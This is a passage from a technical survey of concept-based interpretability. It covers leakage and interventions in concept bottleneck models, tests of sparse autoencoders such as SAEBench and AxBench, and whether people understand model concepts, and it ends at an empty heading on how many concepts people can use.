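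To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, L_int, which is the task loss computed with every concept value replaced by the true one and the residual left in place. Minimising L_int provably maximises sufficiency if corrections are already localised and the label predictor is flexible enough. There is no such theorem for localisation. The hope is that training favours simple solutions, so that if it keeps supplying the true value of "red light" in one unit, using that unit is easier than encoding the light again elsewhere. In one experiment that supports this, an ordinary network was trained with L_int but no concept loss, and 22 of its units were overwritten with true concept values to compute L_int. Those units ended up predicting their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

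The main test used 22 of the 112 bird attributes. It compared a hybrid model with 500 extra units, trained with L_int, with an independently trained CBM, which should leak very little.

| | Hybrid with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy before corrections | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid's curve also had a larger area, but this alone is weak evidence that corrections helped, because a model whose accuracy stayed at 73% after every correction would have an area of 73. The hybrid's accuracy after several corrections is better evidence. It was higher than that of the independent CBM with all 22 attributes corrected, so the hybrid was using both the corrections and the leaked information.

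Espinosa Zarlenga then tested whether the two models use the concepts in the same way by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights in the label predictor for each species. The hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent CBM. So L_int changes which inputs the label predictor relies on. But the comparison ignores the other inputs, and 500 small weights can have a larger combined effect than five large ones. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. If an input's values are ten times larger, a weight ten times smaller has the same effect.

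Even if a set of concepts is too incomplete to explain why a bird belongs to its species, it can explain why an independent CBM gave its answer, because the label predictor sees nothing else. With the hybrid, a user who knows all 22 concept values still lacks the other 500 numbers that the prediction depends on. The reply to the complaint that people can't follow a leaky model is that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept set, but this confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the bird's species.

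In models trained without L_int or something similar, leakage often made corrections useless. With 22 attributes, the accuracy of several leaky models stayed flat or fell as concepts were corrected, though the same kinds of model improved with correction when they had all 112. L_int does not solve the problem for every design. On animal photographs with only nine labelled concepts, joint CBMs without extra units started out more accurate than independent ones, then lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

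### When a true value makes the answer worse

L_int covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, but in practice a user will check a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when someone corrects only some of them.

Suppose a model counts vehicles using y = c + u, where c is the number of cars, a labelled concept, and u is the number of trucks, which only the residual represents. For a picture of three cars and two trucks, the model predicts four cars and one truck, perhaps because it misclassified a truck as a car, and correctly answers five. A user then corrects c to three, but u stays at one, so the answer becomes four. The answer is now wrong because the correction removed only one of two errors that had cancelled each other out.

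Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = (average loss after correcting S) − (average loss before any correction).

They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In their construction, c and u are independent fair coin flips and the answer is y = c + bu, with b greater than 1. The encoder gets c wrong with a small probability p. The residual z stores whether u differs from the *predicted* c, rather than u itself, so the label predictor has to combine z with the predicted c to recover u.

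When b = 10, c = 1 and u = 0, the correct answer is 1. If the encoder wrongly predicts c = 0, the residual is 0 because u equals the prediction. The label predictor then computes u = 0 and answers 0, which is off by 1. If someone then corrects c to 1, the residual is still 0, so the label predictor computes u = 1 and answers 11, which is off by 10. With p = 0.01, the correction raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though the residual is only 0.08 bits short of full sufficiency.

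The harm can be arbitrarily large because b can be, and sufficiency and localisation are measured in bits, which don't depend on how far apart two answers are. Accuracy, however, stays at 99% in this example, because the model is wrong exactly when the encoder misread c, both before and after the correction. An ordinary intervention curve would be flat. The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but it doesn't show that a classifier's accuracy can fall sharply while they nearly hold.

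To prevent harm along the way, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, L_mono. During training they pick a random set of already corrected concepts, correct one more, and penalise any increase in the task loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it).

The penalty is 0.05 if the loss rises from 0.40 to 0.45, and 0 if the loss falls. The method blocks this penalty from changing the concept predictions directly, so that the model can't reduce it by distorting the concepts.

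One study tested hybrid models on 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. An order counted as harmful if the average loss after any correction was higher than before the first one.

| | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful correction orders | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest rise in loss along the way | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Task accuracy before corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |

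The 91.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because the threshold for harm was a rise in loss of only 0.00000001. A rise of 0.0054 is equivalent to multiplying the probability of the right species by 0.995, for example from 0.800 to 0.796. The benefits were just as small. With L_int alone, correcting all 50 attributes lowered the average loss by only 0.0019, and when the curve is this flat, small changes can easily raise the loss above its starting level. Because the loss is averaged over images, gains on some images could also mask larger harm to others.

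A model can satisfy L_mono by ignoring its concepts, because corrections then never change the loss. L_mono is therefore useful only if the curve also rises. The harm seems to depend on what the concept list leaves out. Lists that left more of the species unexplained had more harmful orders, and simulations with known missing concepts gave the same result.

Another approach is to update the residual when someone corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model the concept and residual values as jointly Gaussian, which gives a simple rule for one concept and one residual value:

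new residual = old residual + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected value − predicted value).

In the vehicle example, suppose the model has learned that overcounting cars goes with undercounting trucks, with a covariance of −1 and a variance of 1. Correcting the car count from four to three then changes the truck count from 1 to 1 + (−1) × (3 − 4) = 2, so the answer stays at five.

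With 22 bird attributes, the model's accuracy rose from 68.2% before any correction to more than 90% with every attribute corrected. A similar model without residual units had 49.0% accuracy before correction. With 500 residual units and no L_int, accuracy barely changed as attributes were corrected, but adding L_int made it rise steeply again. The main experiments vary L_int and the number of residual units but never switch off the update, so they don't show how much the update contributes.

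### Corrections on unfamiliar images

People would most want to correct a model when its input is unusual, such as a noisy x-ray that a doctor can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that leaky models respond least to corrections on such inputs. They added noise to bird photographs and corrected the models' concepts. With every concept corrected, a standard CBM did as well on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but a concept embedding model did much worse on the noisy ones.

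This happens because a correction replaces different things in the two models. In the standard CBM, it writes a fixed number, such as 1, into the concept's unit, so each correction removes some of the effect of the noise. In a concept embedding model, it only selects between two vectors that the network computed from the noisy image. If the vector for "red light present" is normally close to (2, 1) but comes out as (−3, 4) in heavy noise, the corrected model still passes (−3, 4) to the label predictor, which has never learned to interpret it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

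They propose a minimum standard, bounded intervenability. After any set of corrections, on any kind of input, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible predictor that uses only the corrected values. In the car example, this means at least 75% accuracy once someone has confirmed the light and 100% once they have confirmed both concepts, however thick the fog. The standard is useful because it sets a fixed lower bound for the curve, whereas most papers only compare one model's curve with another's.

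Their own model, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed vector plus a correction computed from the image:

vector = fixed part + (1 − H) × image-dependent part,

where H is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and only the fixed part remains. At 0.9, H is 0.47 and the image-dependent part counts for 53%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM responds well to corrections on both familiar and shifted images. The design relies on the encoder being less certain about unfamiliar images, as it was with the noisy birds. It would offer less protection against a change that leaves the encoder confident and wrong.

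Concepts can also help under a distribution shift, even without corrections. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and a joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. Many species share each attribute, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on the concepts and the shift.

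### What an intervention curve can prove

In the earlier example, the encoder swaps "red light" and "pedestrian", the label predictor is the OR rule, and the car is always right without corrections. If someone corrects only "red light", a street with just a pedestrian goes from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and the car drives on, so accuracy falls to 75%. Correcting "pedestrian" as well brings it back to 100%. The right-hand end of the curve can't reveal the swap, because the corrections have replaced everything the encoder produced. In an ordinary CBM, that end measures the label predictor alone, and only the points in between show how well the encoder's remaining outputs work with corrected values.

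A flat curve may mean that the label predictor ignores the concepts, that the predictions were already correct, or that the concepts have little to do with the answer. Huang and colleagues help to separate these explanations by also setting concepts to wrong values. If someone sets both units to 0 at a red light, a car that uses its concepts should drive through, while one that bypasses them will still stop. On the bird dataset, their CBM with better-organised filters lost more accuracy from wrong values than a concept embedding model did, which suggests that its answers depended more on the concepts. They mention that the difference could instead come from the capacity of the bottleneck.

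A curve can prove leakage when compared with a baseline, the accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier given the true values of the 22 bird attributes reached 84.9%. Their model's label predictor is also linear, so when its accuracy passed 90% with all attributes corrected, it must have used other information. A curve that stays below the baseline doesn't show whether the model leaks, since a model can leak and still be inaccurate.

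Average accuracy also doesn't show which answers changed. If corrections fix 15 answers in 100 and break 10, accuracy rises by five points, just as it would if they fixed five and broke none. The difference matters to people who rely on individual answers, so a paper should report how many right answers became wrong at each correction step.

Nearly all published curves rest on the assumption that the corrector never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for this reason, and because they also assumed that all birds of a species share the same attributes. They did leave a concept uncorrected when the relevant body part was hidden in the photograph. If a bird's legs are hidden, for example, telling the model the species' typical leg colour would give it a clue to the answer that no expert could get from the image.

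## How are concepts judged when no labels exist?

Most of the tests described so far compare a concept with labels from an annotator or a simulator. Nobody has labels for everything a large network might represent, so researchers use an algorithm to search for concepts in the network's activations and judge the results by substitutes for labels.

Many of these algorithms put the activations for n inputs into the rows of a matrix A, then search for a matrix V of k directions and a matrix S of weights such that A ≈ SV. In k-means clustering, each row of S has a single 1, so every input belongs to one cluster and each direction is a cluster's average. The ACE method clusters image segments this way. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which ICE uses, lets an input combine several directions as long as no weight is negative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats current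 methods of concept recovery as forms of sparse coding, which describes each input with a few directions from a large collection.

### Sparse autoencoders

For language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It relies on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction and using only a few at a time. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues describe in *SAEBench* (2025), an activation vector x passes through two steps:

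h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the values in h. A feature is one coordinate of h together with its column of W_D. The coordinate measures how active the feature is, and the column is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns together form the dictionary. An SAE typically has many more features than x has dimensions, for example 73,728 features for the 2,304 dimensions of a layer in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

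Newer versions limit the number of active features directly. TopK keeps the k most active ones for each input, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. A Matryoshka SAE is trained with nested dictionaries of several sizes, so that its features range from general to specific.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

The standard scores follow from the training loss. L0 is the average number of active features per input, and explained variance is the R² of the reconstruction. Researchers also put x̂ in place of x, let the language model continue, and measure how well it still predicts the next word:

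loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.5, 2.7 and 10.5, the score is 0.975. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, which means that the model gives the correct next word about 18% less probability on a typical prediction. The score still looks excellent because zeros raise the loss by 8.

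A more serious problem is that different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data. Suppose a network stores "traffic light" in the direction (1, 0) and "red" in the direction (0, 1), and the only red things in the training photographs are traffic lights. Dictionary A, which contains these two directions, and dictionary B, which contains (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), can both reconstruct the network's activations on those photographs.

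| Photograph | Activation | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No traffic light | (0, 0) | nothing active | nothing active |
| Green light | (1, 0) | 1 × (1, 0) | 1 × (1, 0) |
| Red light | (1, 1) | 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) | 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every photograph perfectly. But for a red light, the values in h add up to 2 with dictionary A and 1.41 with dictionary B, so the sparsity penalty favours B. An analyst looking at B's first feature would probably call it "traffic light", although it is never active for a red light.

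Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*, because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one. In a language model, a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. The paper distinguishes absorption from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE replaces "math" with finer features such as "algebra" and "geometry".

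A photograph of a red shop sign would distinguish the two dictionaries. Its activation is (0, 1), which A reconstructs exactly, while B's closest reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5). However, an SAE with three features could learn all three directions and still use the mixed one for red lights.

A tight limit on active features makes this problem worse. If only one feature may be active at a time, dictionary A can no longer reconstruct a red light, but B can. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0, and *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post about the same work, explains that such SAEs exploit correlations between features to improve reconstruction. The post's author knows no reliable way to find the right L0 except training SAEs at many values.

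Even with the correct dictionary, an SAE may not recover the right features. Suppose the network really has a third feature, "ambulance", with direction (0.71, 0.71). An ambulance with strength 1.41 then has the activation (1, 1), the same as a red traffic light. An SAE with exactly the right three directions cannot determine from the activation which one is present. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Marco Fumero (2026) presented at the ICLR workshop on concept representations, derives bounds on this kind of error. The upper bound depends on how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another and on how many features are active. The lower bound comes from instability between the encoder and the decoder, and the paper adds a training penalty to reduce it.

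Theorems that guarantee unique recovery require conditions on the dictionary, such as low similarity between its most similar directions (0.71 in the example). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that little is known about whether real SAEs meet these conditions. It adds that the encoder, a single linear step followed by ReLU, may be too simple to find the right activations even when the dictionary is known. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) supports this with synthetic data, where recomputing the activations separately for each input improved them when the dictionary was good but helped little when it was poor.

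### Tests with planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how often reconstruction quality is misleading. They generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and L0. They then looked for the SAE direction closest to each true direction.

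When all the true features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only three of the 3,200 feature directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. A TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real language models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Ignoring a rare feature adds little to an SAE's average error.

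The training objective seems to be part of the cause. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows mathematically that this objective can reward merging and splitting features even with unlimited data. Cui, Zhang and colleagues derive in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs generally shrink some true features and lose others.

### The completeness score

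Reconstruction treats all of an activation as equally important, though the network may use only part of it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask instead whether the concepts retain what the network needs for its answers. They split a network f into an early part that computes activations and a later part h that turns them into an answer. For each piece of the input, they take the dot product of its activation with every concept vector and set small values to zero. This gives the concept scores v(x). A function g then rebuilds the activations from the scores. The completeness of the concepts is

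η = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a),

where y is the correct answer and a is the accuracy of random guessing. The numerator uses the best g available, which in practice is a small neural network trained for the purpose.

In one experiment, a network classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four discovered concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which means the network would still be about 89% accurate (0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4) if it had only the four concept scores.

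Correct concepts can still get a low completeness score. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of ten independent coin flips came up heads. Concepts that correctly identify nine of the flips have a completeness of 0, because without the tenth flip one can only guess. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values. A concept's Shapley value is the average improvement in the score from adding it, taken over every order in which the concepts can be added. If the answer depends on only two flips, each concept improves the score by 0 when added first and by 1 when added second, so each gets 0.5.

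Completeness, like R², measures the information in all the concepts together, so even a high score doesn't show that each vector stands for one concept. The formula also compares only overall accuracies, so a high score doesn't show that the reconstruction gives the same answers as the network. In a task with two possible answers, if the network is wrong on 10% of inputs and the reconstruction is wrong on a different 10%, completeness is 1 but the two disagree on 20% of inputs.

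Yeh and colleagues also tested their discovery method on pictures of 15 shapes, only five of which affected the answers. For each of the five, they took the discovered direction that detected it best, then averaged the accuracies. Their method reached 0.98, compared with 0.88 for principal component analysis (PCA), 0.86 for k-means and 0.74 for ACE. Their training loss rewards completeness, but also concepts that lie close to actual image patches and differ from one another, so completeness alone may not explain the higher accuracy.

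### Does a written description predict the feature?

An SAE's features have no labels, so researchers use a language model to describe them. In the procedure that Korznikov and colleagues follow, a model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second copy of the model then gets the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature. It predicts which passages those are, and its accuracy is the feature's score.

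Because of the even split, this score can be high despite many false alarms, as AUC can for rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description fits 90% of those passages and 10% of all others. The score is 90%, but in ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the passages that fit the description activate the feature.

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes a harder test of descriptions. For each test setting, the researchers took 500 descriptions of SAE features and had a language model write passages expressing each one. The test sets also include passages that use a related word in a different sense. The feature each description came from should pick out the right passages, but the average AUC was only 0.695. When the researchers instead used labelled passages to choose the best feature for each description, the average rose to 0.917.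 The SAEs therefore usually contained a feature that fit the description better than the original one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which often concern single words instead of broader ideas.

However, a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 on the same test. Passages written to express a concept tend to contain its typical vocabulary, so even a score of 0.917 is weak evidence that a feature tracks the concept's meaning.

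### Do the same features come back?

If an SAE finds structure that exists in the network, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same structure. The evaluator can compare the two dictionaries with a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) that uses the second SAE in place of the true factors. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features were shared between such runs. Chanin (2026) cites this result in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* as a reason to doubt that SAEs identify unique features.

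On synthetic data, stability is a good guide to how well a method recovers the true dictionary and activations. *Beyond SAEs* reports a correlation of 0.90 between a dictionary's stability and how well it matches the true one, and 0.99 for the activations.

But an SAE can make the same mistake in every run. The photographs of traffic lights favour dictionary B whatever the starting point, so repeated runs could agree on it perfectly. Low agreement is also ambiguous. If a network had three times as many features as the SAE can learn, and each run learned a random third of them, two runs would share about 33% of their features even though all of them were real.

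### What happens when someone changes a feature?

None of these criteria shows that the network uses a feature. To test this, researchers steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations, or by setting the feature to a high value, and then examine the text it generates.

Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with other ways to steer two sizes of Gemma-2, including difference-in-means and LoRA. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, and LoRA retrains the model through a small number of extra parameters. Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each concept and method. A language model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single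 0 makes it 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe is among the best detectors but steers worse than the SAEs. Using labels to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A direction can detect a concept very well even if the model does not use that direction to express the concept.

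How well an SAE steers a model depends on which features are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA on *AxBench* when a supervised procedure selects and describes the features. This suggests that the SAEs contained better steering features than the original test used, though finding them took supervision. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. If this holds up, these connections could help researchers choose features without concept labels.

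*AxBench* scores one concept at a time, so it wouldn't reveal whether a feature also changes other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) test for this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar that sets four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), and they could control how strongly two concepts were correlated. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of two language models.

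Most features responded to a single concept, so DCI disentanglement was high. DCI completeness (unrelated to the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues) was low because each concept was spread over many features. A probe generally needed about ten features before its accuracy stopped improving.

Mueller and colleagues also expected steering to be selective. They set the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Selectivity is the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. For example, if steering towards the past tense shifts "past" by 2 and the unrelated values by a total of 4, selectivity is 0.5. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and the correlation in the data.

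These numbers are easy to misread because the sum grows with the number of values tested. The four concepts have 11 values in total, so seven to nine are unrelated to any given target. At a selectivity of 0.25, each unrelated value moves on average about half as much as the target, compared with less than a fifth as much at 0.84. The steering was also strong, at five times the normal maximum, and gentler steering might have fewer side effects.

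Each feature caused side effects by itself, affecting several concepts when steered. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00), so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. A feature that responds to one concept therefore does not necessarily control only that concept.

### *SAEBench* and the tests of its tests

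Karvonen and colleagues combined many of these criteria in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and scored them on eight measures. Two are loss recovered and the accuracy of automatic descriptions. The other six are:

- **Sparse probing:** how well a probe predicts a labelled concept from the one, two or five most relevant features.
- **Absorption:** how often a general feature, such as the one for a word's first letter, fails and a more specific feature takes over.
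- **RAVEL:** whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
- **Unlearning:** whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but leaves other knowledge intact.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR):** whether switching off features for, say, gender repairs a classifier that confuses gender with profession.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP):** whether switching off the features for one class harms the probe for that class and spares the others.

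Most of these measures need some concept labels, but only for testing. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other measures. In the usual range of L0, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than the best SAE types but scored highest on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and descriptions but made absorption worse for nearly every SAE type.

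Chanin, who also worked on *SAEBench*, later audited six of its evaluations by running each one five times on the same SAE, so any variation in the scores was noise. For sparse probing with a newer collection of 113 datasets, a difference between two SAEs needs to be only 0.004 to 0.008 to be reliable. For TPP with 50 features switched off, it needs to be 0.083, and the average score was 0.094.

He then trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with 16,384 known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered the true directions. He also included a perfect SAE, built from the true features. Sparse probing scores matched recovery fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on features the SAEs had room to learn. TPP scores with ten features switched off had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.03). On SCR, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35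 trained ones, and with 500 features switched off, SAEs with better recovery tended to get lower scores (−0.64). On a real language model, both TPP and SCR scores fell during training when 500 features were switched off.

Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP, the metrics behind two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered no more features than BatchTopK SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test, but that test lacked the structure of general and specific features that Matryoshka SAEs are designed for. Sparse probing can miss differences between SAEs. With 16 features per probe, nearly every trained SAE detected single true features with over 99% accuracy, although their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

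### How well do partly random SAEs score?

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much of a good score depends on learning. They trained SAEs on real language models with part of each SAE fixed at or kept close to its random starting values. They froze the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

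The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones. Their descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. According to the paper's summary, they scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to an unrelated direction, which leaves a lot of room to learn, and the encoder trains freely. The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and most of their scores differ from those of ordinary SAEs. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and RAVEL from about 0.73 to around 0.6. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7.

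Sparse probing is the exception. At an L0 of 225, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Sparse probing uses only the encoder's output, and the encoder was still trained, so the random decoder need not lower the score. But freezing the encoder instead lowered the score by only 0.05. With tens of thousands of features, chance matches can raise this score as they raise MCC. A frozen SAE of the same size can serve as the noise baseline.

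## Do people understand the concepts as the model uses them?

A unit can do well on all the tests described so far and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose annotators marked "red light" whenever any traffic light in the photograph was red, and the encoder learned exactly that. The unit matches its labels, leaks no other information and depends on a single factor. But a passenger who takes "red light" to mean a light facing her own lane will think her light is red when only the light for cross traffic is.

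### The person as a second observer

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat the person as a second observer alongside the machine. Hidden factors produce an image, which the machine turns into representations and the person turns into concepts of her own. Her concepts need not match the hidden factors. For example, most people don't know the biology that ripens an apple, but they can use the concept "redness". Concepts also differ between people. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which most patients don't understand.

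Marconato and colleagues use a name transfer game to define when a person and a model can communicate. The person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the model's units. She turns a knob, which changes the scene, and watches which unit responds. If she can tell which unit corresponds to the knob, she gives that unit the knob's name. With the swapped encoder, the "red light" knob changes the unit labelled "pedestrian", so she would exchange the two labels. In practice, analysts use images annotated with the person's concepts instead of knobs.

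The game works if the machine's units are aligned with her concepts. Each unit m_j must then have the form

m_j = μ_j(h_π(j), n_j),

where h_π(j) is one human concept and n_j is independent noise. There are two conditions:

- **No mixing:** while the concept h_π(j) stays fixed, the unit does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts.
- **Monotonicity:** as the concept increases, the unit's average value always rises or always falls.

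Marconato and colleagues prove that the no-mixing condition is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is therefore stricter, as these two units for room temperature show.

| Room temperature | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C | 40 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Both units are disentangled and leak no other information, because they depend only on temperature. Unit A falls steadily as the temperature rises, so someone who turns up the heat soon understands it. Unit B rises and then falls, so a value of 10 can mean 10 °C or 30 °C, and a person who names it "temperature" will misread it. Someone who already thinks in terms of "mildness", the closeness to 20 °C, would find unit B aligned with that concept and unit A confusing.

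Monotonicity is a cautious requirement. A unit that outputs 3, 0, 2 and 1 for zero, one, two and three cars isn't monotonic, but a person could memorise the code. Sometimes a block of units together corresponds to several human concepts, as when a machine stores a position as an angle and a distance, while a person thinks of left–right and up–down. Marconato and colleagues allow such blocks if the person can work out the translation in both directions, and they leave the question of when people can do this to user studies.

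### When human concepts depend on one another

Heating a metal bar also changes its colour, so a change in temperature affects the model's colour unit as well as its temperature unit. Both units may still be perfectly aligned with their concepts, even though the colour unit could appear to mix the two. To check, someone can fix the colour by painting the bar and then heat it. If the colour unit is aligned, it will stay the same. Alignment also allows two units for temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, since a person can trace both back to the same concept.

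The game covers only changes that the person makes to the world. A concept intervention changes the machine instead, which can have different results. If someone sets the temperature unit of an ordinary concept bottleneck model to 900 °C, the colour unit keeps its old value, although the person would expect the bar to glow. Marconato and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, an aligned causal abstraction, in which changes to the machine's variables must have the same consequences as the matching changes to the person's concepts.

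Measuring alignment is still difficult. It can be measured using DCI with a linear probe, but this penalises units that are monotonic but curved. Marconato and colleagues prefer to test for mixing separately, then take many pairs of concept values and check whether larger differences in the concept produce larger differences in the representation. This check can also penalise monotonic units that are curved. For example, a unit that squares a temperature between 0 and 4 degrees is monotonic, but its output changes by 4 between 0 and 2 degrees and by 7 between 3 and 4, so the smaller temperature difference produces the larger change. Ranking the values themselves, rather than the differences between them, would avoid this problem. Marconato and colleagues know of no metric that suits concepts that depend on one another.

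The annotations should also come from the person who will use the model. Matching the model's states to that person's concepts may take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 annotated examples if the states are an arbitrary recoding of ten yes-or-no concepts, but only about ten if each unit is aligned with one concept.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

Many user studies measure simulatability, which is how accurately a person predicts the model's output. This is an experimental version of the inference equivariance described earlier. In *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), participants first learn about the task and the model's important concepts, then study examples of its predictions with explanations, and finally predict its output for new examples without explanations.

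The last condition matters because an explanation can reveal the answer. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts unaided, then predicted the model's output while looking at how much each concept contributed to each class. They could do well by picking the class with the largest contributions, without understanding the concepts.

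People can also predict a model's answers by solving the task themselves. If a model identifies 90% of birds correctly, a birdwatcher who always names the right species will match its answers 90% of the time without using the explanation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) therefore scores separately whether participants chose the model's answer and whether they chose the true species. Participants also rated their confidence on a four-option scale. With the paper's own method, their confidence averaged 2.95 when they were right and 2.32 when they were wrong, so they had some sense of their own mistakes.

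Human studies are expensive, so Poché and colleagues use language models as stand-ins for people. They ran 24,560 experimental settings on GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation was the best of six methods overall. Singular value decomposition scored higher on several standard metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the model's outputs. Such metrics can mislead partly because they don't account for how a concept is presented, for example as the five words that activate it most or as a short label. Poché and colleagues stress that these simulations do not replace human studies, partly because a language model isn't subject to fatigue when reading long lists and so is a poor guide to how many concepts a person can handle.

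### How many concepts can people use?

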